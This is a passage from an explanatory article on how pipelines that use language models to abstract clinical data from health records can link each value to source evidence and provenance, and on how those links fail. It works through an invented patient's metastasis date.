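# Linking LLM-extracted clinical data to source evidence

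## Turning health records into research data with language models

Researchers who study how patients fare in ordinary care, outside clinical trials, take much of their data from health records. Clinicians wrote those records to treat patients and bill for it, so the facts a study needs, such as when a cancer spread or why a patient stopped taking a drug, are often in the middle of a paragraph. Somebody has to read the paragraph and enter the answer in a table. Research teams now give some of that reading to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of their pipelines attach a source link to each answer, which is a stored pointer to the passage that should support it, so that a person can check the answer without rereading the whole record. Whether this makes the data trustworthy depends on what the record contains, how the study defines its variables,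 and how the software gets from one to the other.

### What a health record contains

Some of the information in an electronic health record is stored in coded fields, such as a date of birth, a blood-test result, or a diagnosis code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Software can read these fields directly, and they are good evidence for some purposes. Flatiron (2018), a company that compiles cancer data from health records, compared ICD codes for the site of a metastasis (a tumor that has spread from where the cancer began) with what human readers found in the notes of 14,699 breast cancer patients. The codes were highly specific: few patients without a metastasis at a given site had the code for one.

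Much clinical information never reaches a coded field. In *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that the cancer registry had at least one metastasis field missing or unknown for 54% of an initial 1,260 lung cancer patients at one center. The information, where it existed, was spread across radiology reports, progress notes and discharge documents. Such free text makes up most of the record, and charts can be very long. In *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) worked with 100 breast cancer patients at Stanford whose median chart ran to about 3,100 pages.

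Health records also contain scanned documents, typically letters and test results from other hospitals. These look like any other page on screen, but software has to process them as images. They may also be missing from the data, because researchers usually work from a warehouse, a copy of the record set up for research, which can leave things out. Stanford's warehouse keeps no images, scanned documents or screenshots. When Dickerson and colleagues ran their pipeline on a second group of 97 patients, one of its errors concerned a cancer recurrence documented only in outside hospital notes, which the warehouse did not have.

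### Data elements and their definitions

The study needs a set of data elements, each of which is the value of one research variable for one patient, such as "date of metastatic diagnosis: 14 March 2024". The variable needs a written definition because a record usually contains several dates that could fit it.

Cancer registries have disagreed for years about which event sets the date of diagnosis. *Date of Diagnosis*, a page of the Kentucky Cancer Registry (KCR) manual, gives the example of a breast scan suspicious for malignancy on 13 February and a positive biopsy on 28 February, and uses 13 February as the date of diagnosis. SEER (2026), the registry program of the US National Cancer Institute, ruled on a prostate patient whose MRI showed highly suspicious lesions on 4 January 2023 but whose biopsy did not prove cancer until 20 May 2024. SEER's own manual allowed the MRI date, but a second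 national rulebook required a biopsy or a doctor's definitive statement, so the same man had two diagnosis dates more than 16 months apart. Since June 2026, SEER has followed the second approach in such prostate cases, using the date of the biopsy or the statement, whichever came first.

Those rules cover a cancer's first diagnosis, but metastasis raises the same problem. *Genomic analysis of early-stage lung cancer reveals a role for TP53 mutations* uses radiologists' reports and oncologists' notes to date each metastasis to when disease first appeared at the distant site. Another study could reasonably require tissue confirmation.

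In an invented example, a study of that second kind defines the date of metastatic diagnosis as the date of tissue confirmation, meaning the day a doctor took the sample that proved the metastasis. On 3 March 2024, a radiologist reporting a CT scan called a lesion in a patient's liver suspicious. A biopsy on 14 March confirmed metastasis. But the record also holds a scanned letter from another hospital, dated January, that reports a positive biopsy. The study's pipeline returns 3 March 2024 and attaches a genuine quotation from the CT report.

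The date 3 March is wrong under the study's definition. The obvious correction, 14 March, is also wrong, because the letter dates tissue confirmation to January at the latest. The 3 March date would be right if the letter did not exist and the study had used Kentucky's rule.

### Chart abstraction by hand

Chart abstraction, which means reading patient records and entering defined variables into a research dataset, is slow. *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records* describes abstractors paging through electronic records screen by screen, facing many of the same problems they had with paper records. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, report that a local cancer registrar handles hundreds of cases a year at several hours each, and that research-ready data can take up to three years to come out of the central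 state registry.

Abstracting data from medical records is also error-prone. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, reviewed 93 papers and pooled their error rates, counting wrong values as a share of values inspected. The pooled rate for medical record abstraction was 6.57% (95% confidence interval 5.51 to 7.72). When one person typed data from a structured form into a database, the rate was 0.29%, and having two people type it independently lowered the rate to 0.14%. So reading the record and choosing values introduces far more errors than typing them. At 6.57%, a dataset with 20 variables would average 1.3 wrong values per patient.

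That figure is the usual benchmark for machines, but it is a rough one. The papers date from 1978 to 2008, before most studies entered data through web forms with built-in checks. Error rates in individual abstraction studies ranged from 70 to 2,784 per 10,000 fields. Few studies had a control group, and they checked the data against different sources, including the medical record, a second dataset or a repeat interview. Garza and colleagues note that counting rules, such as whether a date a few days off counts as an error and whether empty fields go into the denominator, can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

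*Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a careful manual process. Thirty US sites abstracted the records of about 1,800 newborns with opioid withdrawal, with up to 312 data elements per infant. The team wrote an abstraction guideline and trained everyone on it. At each site, a second abstractor, who could not see the first one's work, repeated the first three cases and then one case in every 25. A program listed the disagreements, and the two abstractors settled them by going back to the record with staff from the coordinating center. Across 215 repeated cases they found 2,394 disagreements, of which 573 were errors by the first abstractor. These errors affected about 1.2% of all fields, or 3.0% of the fields that contained data.

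The second reading is expensive, but people and machines both make errors that someone can find only by returning to the record. An automatic check can reject a birth date in the future or a body weight of 900 kilograms, but not a plausible wrong value.

### How an LLM pipeline does the same work

A pipeline starts by choosing documents. Fuchs and colleagues had 1.7 million reports on 5,939 cancer patients. They kept five report types that two oncologists had picked as most relevant, and only reports written between 60 days before and 365 days after diagnosis, which cut the median from 202 reports per patient to 39. They took the diagnosis date from the registry, which a team looking for an unknown date could not do. The invented patient's January letter is lost at this step because it is an image and the pipeline reads only text. No later step can recover it.

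Even the chosen documents may be too long, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and its accuracy tends to fall as the text grows. Dickerson and colleagues therefore split each document into chunks of about a paragraph and retrieved the promising ones for each variable. They combined searches for exact words, a ranking formula called BM25 that scores chunks by the search terms they contain, and embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings can match without sharing words. Balaji and colleagues used a cruder filter. If a note contained any term from a list of cancer words, they kept only the sentences with those terms, which shortened the text by about 71%. Any such step can lose the decisive sentence. A search for "metastasis" will find the CT report in the invented record but may miss a pathology report that reads "liver,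 core biopsy: adenocarcinoma".

To extract a value, the pipeline then sends the model the retrieved text and a prompt that specifies the variable, its definition, the allowed values and the answer format. Fuchs and colleagues built their prompts from the official data dictionary and coding manual, and had the model return a coded value with an explanation. Pipelines that link values to their sources often also ask the model for an evidence span, the exact text in the record that supports the value.

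A patient's notes may yield several candidate values for the same variable, which the pipeline then has to merge. The rule can be simple for a yes-or-no variable. Balaji and colleagues, for example, counted a patient in their smaller test group as having metastasis if at least one note was positive. Dates are harder, because a rule that takes the earliest mention would select the suspicious scan of 3 March over the biopsy of 14 March. Dickerson and colleagues' pipeline looked for the date of diagnosis in pathology reports first and clinical notes second, which would probably have produced 14 March here.

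The merged value then has to fit the study's codes. Doctors may write "last spring" where a date field requires eight digits. Human registrars have conventions for converting such phrases (in Kentucky, "spring" becomes April), so a date that looks exact in a dataset may be an estimate. When the stronger models tested by Fuchs and colleagues could not establish a full date, they tended to give only the month or the year. Dates were the hardest variables for every model tested, and the researchers suspect this is because the date is often in a report's header data rather than its prose.

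Last, the pipeline stores the result. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (2026) describes a system at the University of California, San Francisco, that extracts 16 data elements from each prostate MRI report. It keeps its prompts under version control in the research database, checks every answer against a schema (a formal description of the expected fields and types), writes the values back to the database and lets researchers compare them with the source report. It completed all 1,800 reports in a trial run, but completion doesn't measure accuracy, for which the team relied on earlier studies. A schema check would accept "2024-03-03" as a valid date even if the report gave a different one.

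A well-run pipeline also stores the full history of each element (its provenance), including the source documents, processing steps, model and prompt versions, and any human edits.

### How values go wrong

Errors can enter at any of these steps, and they differ in what a reader would have to see in order to notice them.

| Error | What has happened | With the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | Nothing in the record supports the value | The pipeline returns 9 April, a date in none of the documents |
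| Wrong value | The right text is there, but the model misreads or miscopies it | It returns 4 March from the report of the 14 March biopsy |
| Missed value | The record holds the answer and the pipeline returns nothing | It returns "not found" |
| Wrong patient or date | The fact is real but belongs to another person or another event | It returns the date of a parent's diagnosis from the family history, or the day the pathologist signed the report |
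| Misapplied definition | The model reads the text correctly, but the fact does not meet the study's definition | It returns 3 March, from the CT report |

Balaji and colleagues give some reason to look for sources of error other than invented values, which have been the center of public worry about LLMs. They reviewed all 23 cases in which their best model disagreed with the registry on whether a lung cancer had spread, and attributed only two to the model misreading clear text. In six, the wording was ambiguous, such as "cannot be ruled out". In another six, the relevant note seemed to be missing from what the model received. In the other nine, the notes plainly documented metastasis and the registry was wrong or out of date. The study tested one model on one yes-or-no question in 116 patients, so the proportions will not carry over to dates or drug histories. Still, most of these disagreements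 came from the documents or the registry, and a better model would be of limited help with those.

A single extracted value can also have more than one error. The invented patient's date of 3 March reflects both a misapplied definition and a missing document, and correcting the use of the definition would still leave the document missing.

### The argument for source links

If plausible errors come to light only when someone checks the record, linking each extracted value to its source sentence seems an obvious remedy. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods, proposes a framework in which the model must return source passages and reviewers judge doubtful cases with the evidence highlighted. It also recommends version control, regression tests and logs, and lists automation bias, the tendency to accept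 a machine's output without enough checking, among the risks.

The stronger claim, that linking every value to its source makes the data trustworthy, needs five premises:

1. Every value has a link to a real passage in the record.
2. The passage supports the value. Read under the variable's definition, it is enough to establish it.
3. The errors that matter can be seen from the passage.
4. Reviewers look at the passage and judge it correctly.
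5. The corrected dataset is fit for its study.

The claim depends on all five, which require different kinds of evidence. A program can test most of the first by searching the record for the quoted words. Checking the second requires someone who knows the definition. The fourth concerns human behavior, and the fifth depends on what the study is trying to estimate.

The first premise holds for the invented patient because the quotation is genuine, but the second fails because a suspicious lesion on a scan is not tissue confirmation. A reviewer who checks only that the quotation is real will accept 3 March. A reviewer who also applies the definition will reject that date, look for the biopsy and enter 14 March, with a link to a pathology report that establishes metastasis on that day. Neither passage indicates that the January letter exists. Entering 14 March is harmless if the study only counts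 patients whose cancer had spread by the end of 2024, but if the study measures survival from metastatic diagnosis, this patient's survival time will start at least six weeks late.

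## What a source link records and how pipelines create one

When a reviewer changes the invented patient's date from 3 March to 14 March, the research team needs to keep more than the new date, because a later reader may ask which sentence supports it, where the old date came from, why the model chose the old date, or who made the change. Each question needs a different record, and the names for these records overlap. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) uses "provenance" for a link between two sentences, which is only a small part of a value's history.

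### Source links, provenance, explanations and audit trails

In the invented record, the source link connects the date 3 March 2024 to the words "Liver lesion suspicious for metastasis" in the CT report. A reviewer can compare the two, but the link does not record which model, prompt or other documents the pipeline used.

Provenance covers all of that and includes the source link. Because provenance lists the documents sent to the model, anyone who compares that list with the full record can see that the January letter was never sent.

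A model's explanation is text that the model writes about its own answer, such as "The CT report documents liver metastasis on 3 March, so this is the date of diagnosis". Fuchs and colleagues asked the model for one with every coded value. The example above would help a reviewer notice the misapplied definition, because it describes a suspicious lesion as a documented metastasis. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached the date. In *ACL-Verbatim*, a study of question answering over research papers, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) warn that convincing but wrong explanations can make users trust a model too much. Source links have a similar limit, because even a genuine quotation that supports the value does not show that the model's answer depended on the cited passage, a property called citation faithfulness.

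An audit trail is a time-stamped log of who or what created or changed a data element, and when. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, has separate formats for provenance and auditing. Under HL7's *Resource Provenance*, the application that creates or changes the data prepares the provenance record. Audit records come from software that logs events as they happen. Those events can include someone just opening a document, which provenance records are not meant to capture (*provenance vs audit it is not*, 2016). For the invented patient, provenance would include the reviewer's change to 14 March, while a log that covers reading could also show whether the reviewer had opened the pathology report first. Regulators set their own rules for what an audit trail must contain.

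### How precisely a link points

Links can lead to a whole document or to a few characters, and the difference determines how much a reviewer still has to search for. With the invented patient's pathology report, the options look like this:

| The link leads to | Example | What the reviewer must still find |
|---|---|---|
| A document | The pathology report | The relevant passage, anywhere in the report |
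| A section | "Final diagnosis" | The relevant sentence, and the biopsy date, which is in the header |
| A sentence | "Liver, core biopsy: adenocarcinoma, consistent with known primary" | The biopsy date |
| Character positions | The date in the header and the diagnosis further down, both highlighted | Only the surrounding context, if the reviewer wants it |

Document links are the easiest to make. In *Mobile Cross-Enterprise Document Data Element Extraction (mXDE)*, a specification for extracting data from shared health documents, the provenance of extracted data links to exactly one source document. Parambath and colleagues object that such links leave clinicians searching through long notes, and the clinicians in their study made the same complaint.

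A link to a whole document is more useful when the document is short. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, built a pipeline called xllm for a patient database at Mount Sinai in New York. The median patient there had 269 notes, and the median note had 1,476 characters, or roughly 250 words. A reviewer can read a note of that length in about a minute, but would still have to do most of the work of finding the evidence in a 20-page discharge summary.

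Character positions identify a passage exactly, but only in one version of a note. If a doctor adds a paragraph at the top, every later character moves. Software that removes names and shifts dates to protect privacy also moves characters, so positions from a research copy may not match the hospital's original. For a link to survive these changes, it needs to record the note's version and the quoted words as well as the positions. Some teams also store a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character does.

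A very narrow link can also mislead. If the software highlights only "metastasis" in the CT report, a hurried reviewer may miss "suspicious for" just before it. Evidence spans have no standard length. When Recski and colleagues marked the text that best answered a query, they kept 92 of about 4,700 characters in one passage and 1,447 of 1,902 in another.

### Standards for storing links and provenance

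In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model of provenance with three basic concepts. An entity is a thing, such as the CT report, the prompt or the data element. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened.

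In these terms, the extraction for the invented patient was an activity that used the CT report and the prompt to generate the value 3 March 2024, with the pipeline's software as the agent. The review was a second activity that used that value and the pathology report to generate 14 March 2024, with the reviewer as the agent. A reader can trace the final date back through both activities to the documents.

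HL7 adapted PROV for health data. Its main current standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), divides health data into units called resources, such as an observation or a document. A Provenance resource describes a single activity. Its `target` is the data that the activity created or changed, and other fields record the time, the activity, the agents and the entities. The extraction and the review therefore need separate Provenance resources that point to the same target. Every entity also has a role, and two of the roles suit extraction. Health Samurai's *Provenance Entity Role* defines "source" as an input to the activity and "quotation" as something that an agent other than its author copied in full or in part.

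An entity entry in a FHIR Provenance resource has a role, a reference to the document and, optionally, an agent. It has no field for a position inside the document, so a team that wants to store evidence spans has to add its own extension. HL7 also allows references that do not resolve, as long as they identify the document unambiguously, so a valid Provenance resource can point to a document that nobody can open. These details come from a ballot draft of FHIR release 6, and release 5 is still the official version.

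HL7 is also drafting *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to marking data that AI has produced or altered. A first version went to ballot in January 2026. The project was still working through the comments in August, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026). The working draft changes regularly and is not an authorized HL7 publication.

Under that draft, every resource that AI produced or altered, even in a single field, must carry a label with the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). A team can also label the individual field. The label does not indicate how much the AI did or whether a clinician checked the output. An earlier draft left the label optional because HL7 thought labeling could have adverse effects in some uses.

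The details go into a Provenance resource, which is still optional. It can identify the AI system and its version, the prompt, the patient data the system received and the person who verified the output. It can also point to a model card, which describes the model and how its developer trained it. HL7 has since added a way to record how certain the AI's inference was. Because so much of this is optional, the draft forbids software from treating a missing Provenance resource as evidence that no AI was involved.

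The guide covers only how to disclose AI use, not how to detect it or validate the results. HL7 describes the labels as declarations by the system that produced the data. One of the guide's worked examples, *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results*, covers laboratory results that an AI system read from a PDF. A Provenance resource of this kind can point to the PDF, but it needs an extension to point to the line with the result.

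Researchers who pool data from several hospitals often use a different format, the OMOP Common Data Model, which gives every database the same tables so that one analysis can run on all of them. Its NOTE_NLP table has a row for each term that software finds in a note. The table's 14 fields cover four things:

- **Where the term is.** `note_nlp_id` identifies the row, `note_id` the note and `section_concept_id` the section. `offset` gives the character position, `lexical_variant` the exact words and `snippet` some of the text around them.
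- **What it means.** `note_nlp_concept_id` and `note_nlp_source_concept_id` hold codes for the term.
- **What found it.** `nlp_system` holds the name and version of the software, and `nlp_date` and `nlp_datetime` record when it ran.
- **How the note uses it.** `term_exists` records whether the patient really has or had the condition, `term_temporal` whether it is past or present, and `term_modifiers` any other qualifications.

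A row for the CT report could hold the word "metastasis", its position and a code for cancer that has spread to the liver. The `term_exists` field is harder to fill in. It should be false if the note rules out the condition, treats it as very unlikely or attributes it to a relative, but "suspicious for" is somewhere between very unlikely and certain. The table also has no field for the date of diagnosis, which is the value the study is meant to collect, or for the study's definition, the prompt, the version of the note or the reviewer.

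NOTE_NLP can still work on a very large scale. Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues, in *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events*, used it for mentions of suicidal behavior in a Spanish database with more than 2 billion records. In their system, one model classifies each text, and uncertain cases (about 9%) go to an LLM or a human reviewer. The final classification may therefore come from the first model, the LLM or a reviewer, and NOTE_NLP can record which only in its `nlp_system` field.

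### A complete record for one value

None of these formats holds everything a reader might want to know about the invented patient's date without additions. A full record, in whatever format, could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Data element | Patient 0417, date of metastatic diagnosis |
| Definition | Date of tissue confirmation (data dictionary, version 3) |
| Current value | 14 March 2024 |
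| Source of current value | Pathology report, note 88213, version 2 |
| Evidence spans | Characters 58–80: "Collected: 14 Mar 2024"; characters 412–477: "Liver, core biopsy: adenocarcinoma, consistent with known primary" |
| Earlier value | 3 March 2024 |
| Source of earlier value | CT report, note 87950, version 1, characters 1204–1242: "Liver lesion suspicious for metastasis" |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings; run on 9 September 2026 at 10:42 |
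| Prompt | Metastatic date prompt, version 7, with the full text |
| Documents sent to the model | 41 reports, each with its identifier and version |
| Documents not sent | One scanned letter from another hospital (image only) |
| Merging rule | Earliest date wins, version 2; other candidates not kept |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 12, 11 September 2026 at 14:05 |
| Change and reason | 3 March to 14 March; "CT only suspicious, biopsy confirms" |

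Positions start at zero, and the end position is the one just after the last character, as is common in software. If another program counts from one, its highlights will be off by one character.

The current value needs two evidence spans because the date is in the header of the pathology report and the diagnosis is further down. A system that allows one span per value would have to leave one of them out.

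The row for documents not sent is unusual. PROV and FHIR can record what an activity used, and HL7 recommends recording the inputs partly so that users can work out what the AI did not have, but someone must then compare the list of inputs with the whole record. A pipeline can easily make that comparison itself and store the result. For this patient, that row is the only sign of the January letter.

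A full record also contains a lot of private information. The prompt may include whole clinical notes, so it needs the same protection as the notes.

### Asking the model for a quotation

The most direct way to create a link is to have the model return it with the value. Each request in xllm contains general instructions, the definition and allowed values of each variable, the patient's age, sex and identifier, and a chunk of the notes. If the model finds a value, it returns the value, a quotation and the note's `note_id`. When a reviewer clicks the value, the interface opens that note and highlights the quoted passage.

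Because the model writes all three parts, any of them can be wrong. A model may spell out an abbreviation in a quotation, join two sentences that were paragraphs apart, or attach a real quotation to the wrong note. Software can catch most of these errors with a verbatim check, which searches the source for the quoted words. A pipeline can also avoid wrong identifiers by sending the model one note at a time and adding the `note_id` itself.

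A quotation can match the source exactly and still omit the evidence for the extracted value. To support the date 14 March, for example, a model might quote only "Liver, core biopsy: adenocarcinoma". Those words are in the report, so they pass the verbatim check, but they contain no date.

### Asking the model for line numbers

A model that returns only line numbers cannot misquote the source. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of clinical guidelines, asked models which lines answered a question, and used software to copy out those lines. They compared this with telling the model to copy the relevant sentences word for word. The study used guidelines, not patient records, but a pipeline could number the lines of a clinical note in the same way.

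On 96 questions about short hospital guidelines, gpt-oss-120b's line-number answers contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% for direct copying. But they averaged 109 words, compared with 45 for copying, and only 54% of their words were in the reference answer, compared with 79% for copying. Clinicians who reviewed the line-number answers found no major omissions but found unnecessary material in 29% of them. Longer documents made the problem worse. With full national guidelines, GPT-5 mini's line-number answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers.

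Results on the 96 questions may also overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers wrote the reference answers by selecting lines from the guidelines. In another test, where clinicians wrote the answers in their own words, the advantage in recovered words fell from 11 percentage points to 4 and was not statistically significant. But that test had only 50 questions, and its guidelines had six times as many lines, so the clinicians' wording may not fully explain the difference.

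Ive and colleagues also had models copy the smallest safe set of sentences and label what each one contributed, such as the answer itself or a necessary detail. Such labels would suit the invented patient's date, where one span supplies the day and the other the diagnosis. But the pressure to be brief led to omissions, and clinicians found major ones in 17% of these answers.

In chart abstraction, the extra lines would give reviewers more to read, but reviewers would notice them more easily than a wrong line number. If the model returns 41 instead of 14, the software copies the wrong line, and the verbatim check passes because that text does appear in the note. Line breaks in health records can also split a sentence, leaving "suspicious for" on one line and "metastasis" on the next. Numbering sentences instead of lines avoids this if the software can tell where sentences end, which is not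 easy in notes full of abbreviations and lists.

### Finding character positions with software

Google's LangExtract, an open-source library from 2025, searches the source for text that a model quotes. The user describes the task and supplies a few worked examples. The model returns the text of each extraction, and the library records where that text starts and ends in the source. If there is no exact match, the library can try an approximate one, which it labels as approximate. An extraction that it cannot place gets no positions, which a pipeline can treat as a warning.

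The resulting link points to real text, but possibly the wrong text. Doctors often copy earlier notes into new ones, so a phrase such as "liver metastasis" may occur dozens of times in a record, and the software may highlight an occurrence that the model did not use. Approximate matching can also link the model's quote to a passage with the opposite meaning, because the two may differ only by a "no". Reviewers should therefore see the source text, not the model's version of it.

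A model can also mark the source text directly. Recski and colleagues trained a small model to label each token (a word or part of a word) as evidence or not, and software turned the marked tokens into character spans. The output tended to be fragmented, so they dropped any span shorter than 10 characters and joined spans up to 20 characters apart. They built this system for research papers, and in a health record the 10-character minimum would remove a date written as 14/03/24.

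Their small model also illustrates how hard it is to choose the right span. It scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of human-marked words it found with the share of its own marked words that were right. The best LLM they tested scored 48.7. The test had only 100 query-passage pairs, and the researchers describe the human choices as subjective, so the scores may partly reflect reasonable disagreement over where the evidence starts and stops.

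### Finding a similar passage afterwards

Software can also add a link after the model has finished, by searching for the passage that most resembles the answer. Parambath and colleagues' click-to-inspect interface does this for AI-written summaries of patient records, linking sentences in the summary to sentences in a note. A team would have to adapt it to link data elements. All three authors hold equity in Abstractive Health, the company that owns the interface.

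The summarizing software keeps track of which note each summary sentence came from, so the search covers only that note. The matching software converts the note to plain text, splits it at line breaks, bullets, dashes and runs of two or more spaces, and then divides the pieces into sentences. A model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns the summary sentence and every sentence in the note into embeddings, lists of numbers like those that Dickerson and colleagues used to search records. If *u* is the embedding of the summary sentence and *v* that of a sentence in the note, their cosine similarity is:

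$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers equals 1 when they point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The software links the summary sentence to the sentence in the note with the highest score. It classes the summary sentence as "verified" if that score is at least 0.70 and "unverified" if it is lower, but the link works in both cases.

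The team chose 0.70 by clinical judgment after reviewing matches internally, and did not formally validate it. "Verified" overstates what the score measures, which is how similar two sentences are in content. Sentence embeddings often place pairs such as "liver metastasis" and "no liver metastasis" close together, and they can do the same with sentences that differ only in a date. The software will also find a best match in any note, even if nothing there supports the summary. Because it chooses the passage after the model has written its answer, the link is not evidence of citation faithfulness.

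The invented patient's pathology report would cause two more specific problems. Laboratories often line up headers in columns, with several spaces between "Collected:" and the date. The software splits text at such gaps, so it would separate the date from its label. It also links to only one sentence, so it could not show both the date and the diagnosis. Parambath and colleagues chose a single sentence to keep the screen simple, and the clinicians who tried the interface liked that. But they tried it on two synthetic charts, and the study measured usability, not whether the interface helped anyone catch an error.

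A model can do the searching instead. In another method that Ive and colleagues tested, a model drafts an answer without seeing the guideline, and a second step picks out the guideline sentences that support or correct it. On the long national guidelines, this method recovered about 95% to 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, depending on the model, which was more than any other method. It would be risky for data elements, because a wrong draft could lead the second step to pick whatever text fits it. If the draft answer were 3 March, for example, the second step could easily find the CT report and treat it as support.

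### Merging values from many notes

Whatever the method, the pipeline has to merge the values from individual notes. xllm first discards notes whose titles mark them as irrelevant, then merges the values in two stages.

Stage I covers the variables that do not depend on any others. The model reads each chunk of notes separately, so it may answer the same question many times for one patient, each time with a quotation and a `note_id`. Fixed rules, which Neuse and colleagues call resolver functions, then merge these answers. Other rules use the merged results to select further questions. If a patient has no history of cancer, for example, the pipeline skips the questions about cancer. Stage II sends every chunk to the model again with the selected questions. The pipeline merges those answers too and stores them with the Stage I results.

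Skipping questions saves computing time, but it can turn one missed value into several. If the model overlooks a patient's cancer during the pipeline's Stage I, the pipeline skips the questions about its treatment, and the reviewer gets neither a value nor a link for any of the cancer questions. Neuse and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers could not see values the pipeline had missed. Both models they tested returned nothing for three variables, including family history of cancer, even though the reference standard (the expert-made values used for scoring) contained values for them.

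The right merging rule depends on the variable. The latest answer may be best for current smoking status, while a history of appendectomy needs only one reliable mention. The rule also determines which source link is kept with the value. If the pipeline uses an earliest-date rule and selects 3 March for the invented patient, it loses the link to the pathology report unless it also keeps the rejected candidates.

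Keeping multiple links makes the reviewer's job easier. xllm's interface shows the relevant notes on a timeline, so that a reviewer can follow a change such as a non-smoker becoming a smoker. For the invented patient, a reviewer would see 3 March and 14 March next to each other on the timeline and know there was a conflict to settle, which they couldn't tell from a single link to the CT report.

Agreement between notes can mislead too. Ten notes may all give 14 March as the date because clinicians copied it from the first note. Links to all ten would look like strong support, even though they repeat a single statement. The pathology report would be better evidence than all ten notes together.

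Negative values are the hardest to link to a source. No single passage establishes that a patient's cancer had not spread by the end of 2024, unless a doctor recorded that at the time. The conclusion rests on every document the pipeline searched, so the best available link is a list of those documents and the dates they cover.

### Calculated values and scanned documents

A calculated value has no source passage of its own. Survival time from metastatic diagnosis is the difference between two dates, so its link should lead to both dates and the formula, and each date should link to an evidence span. PROV handles this well because it represents a calculation as an activity that uses some entities and generates another. When the reviewer changes 3 March to 14 March, software can follow the links from that date to the survival time and recalculate it. If the pipeline had linked the survival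 time directly to the CT report, that link would now lead to a passage irrelevant to the corrected value.

When a value has been converted from the quoted text, the record should also contain the conversion rule and the date of the note. Under Kentucky's rule, a doctor's "last spring" becomes April, and the note's date determines the year. Without the rule, a reviewer who sees April next to a quotation that names no month could reasonably conclude that the model made it up.

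Scanned documents first need optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images into text. If the OCR software reads "11 January" as "17 January", the model will copy the mistake, and a verbatim check will pass it because it compares the quotation with the OCR text, not the page. A link to a scan therefore has to lead back to the image, ideally with the page number and the coordinates of a box around the words. The record should also identify the OCR software and its version, since a newer version may produce slightly different text and shift the character positions.

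Ordinary PDF files can have similar problems. The software that Recski and colleagues used to convert research papers replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders, and Ive and colleagues cleaned up their converted guidelines by hand. After changes like these, positions in the text no longer match positions in the original file, so the pipeline has to store a map between the two.

With OCR, the pipeline in the invented patient example might have found the January biopsy and linked the date to a box on the scanned letter. The reviewer would still have to look at the image, because OCR makes many of its mistakes on old faxes and photocopies.

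## Whether the cited passage exists and supports the value

A quotation attached to a value can fail in three ways: it may not be in the record, it may be in the record but not establish the value under the study's definition, or it may establish the value without having influenced the model's answer. The table gives four possible links for the invented patient, whose study requires tissue confirmation. It leaves out the January letter because none of the linked passages mentions it.

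| Value | Quotation | In the record? | Supports the value? | Did the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | "Biopsy on 14 March confirmed liver metastasis", which the model pieced together from the pathology report | No | No real passage to assess | No real passage to assess |
| 3 March | "Liver lesion suspicious for metastasis", from the CT report where the model found the date | Yes | No | Yes |
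| 14 March | The collection date and diagnosis in the pathology report, although the model took the date from a later clinic note | Yes | Yes | No |
| 14 March | The same two spans, which the model did use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row has the right date, but its link is useless. A reviewer cannot tell the bottom two rows apart because both have the same value and quotation.

### Whether the quotation exists

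A verbatim check needs a rule for what counts as a match. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 LLMs support answers about clinical guidelines with quotations. They accepted exact matches and matches that differed only in formatting, such as capitals, dashes or spacing. They also accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle if at least two pieces of ten characters or more occurred in the source in the right order. Under this rule, "Liver lesion ... metastasis" would pass as a quotation from the invented CT report, even though it leaves out "suspicious for". Few quotations relied on an ellipsis (at most 7.3% for any model), but a pipeline for health records would do better to reject such quotations.

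Most current models quote published text accurately. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check, and 11 of the 14 models scored above 94%. The exceptions were small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69.0% and GPT-4.1 mini at 66.2%.

Long patient records are harder to quote from. In *EviGen*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) had models predict outcomes from a child's health record, such as a later diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and support each prediction with five verbatim quotations. When GPT-4o mini received the whole record, which averaged about 108,000 tokens, all five quotations matched the notes they cited in only 8.9% of cases. When it received only passages retrieved by a search, all five matched in 73.1% of cases. If quotations fail independently, about 62% of individual quotations matched with the whole record and 94% with retrieved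 passages. To explain the mismatches, Li and colleagues point to the abbreviations and specialized terms in clinical notes, a style that models see little of in training and learn to avoid to keep text readable.

GPT-4o mini is now an old, small model, and a simpler citation format also helps. In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) checked 70,246 values that their pipeline had cited from the records of young people with diabetes and found four that did not match. Each citation was a table entry with a feature, a visit and a value, which is easier to copy than prose.

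A team that uses a capable model, keeps its inputs short and runs a text search can therefore nearly satisfy the first premise, at least for the values the pipeline returns. When a quotation fails the search, someone should check the value before discarding it, since the date may be right even if the model made up the sentence.

### Whether the quotation supports the value

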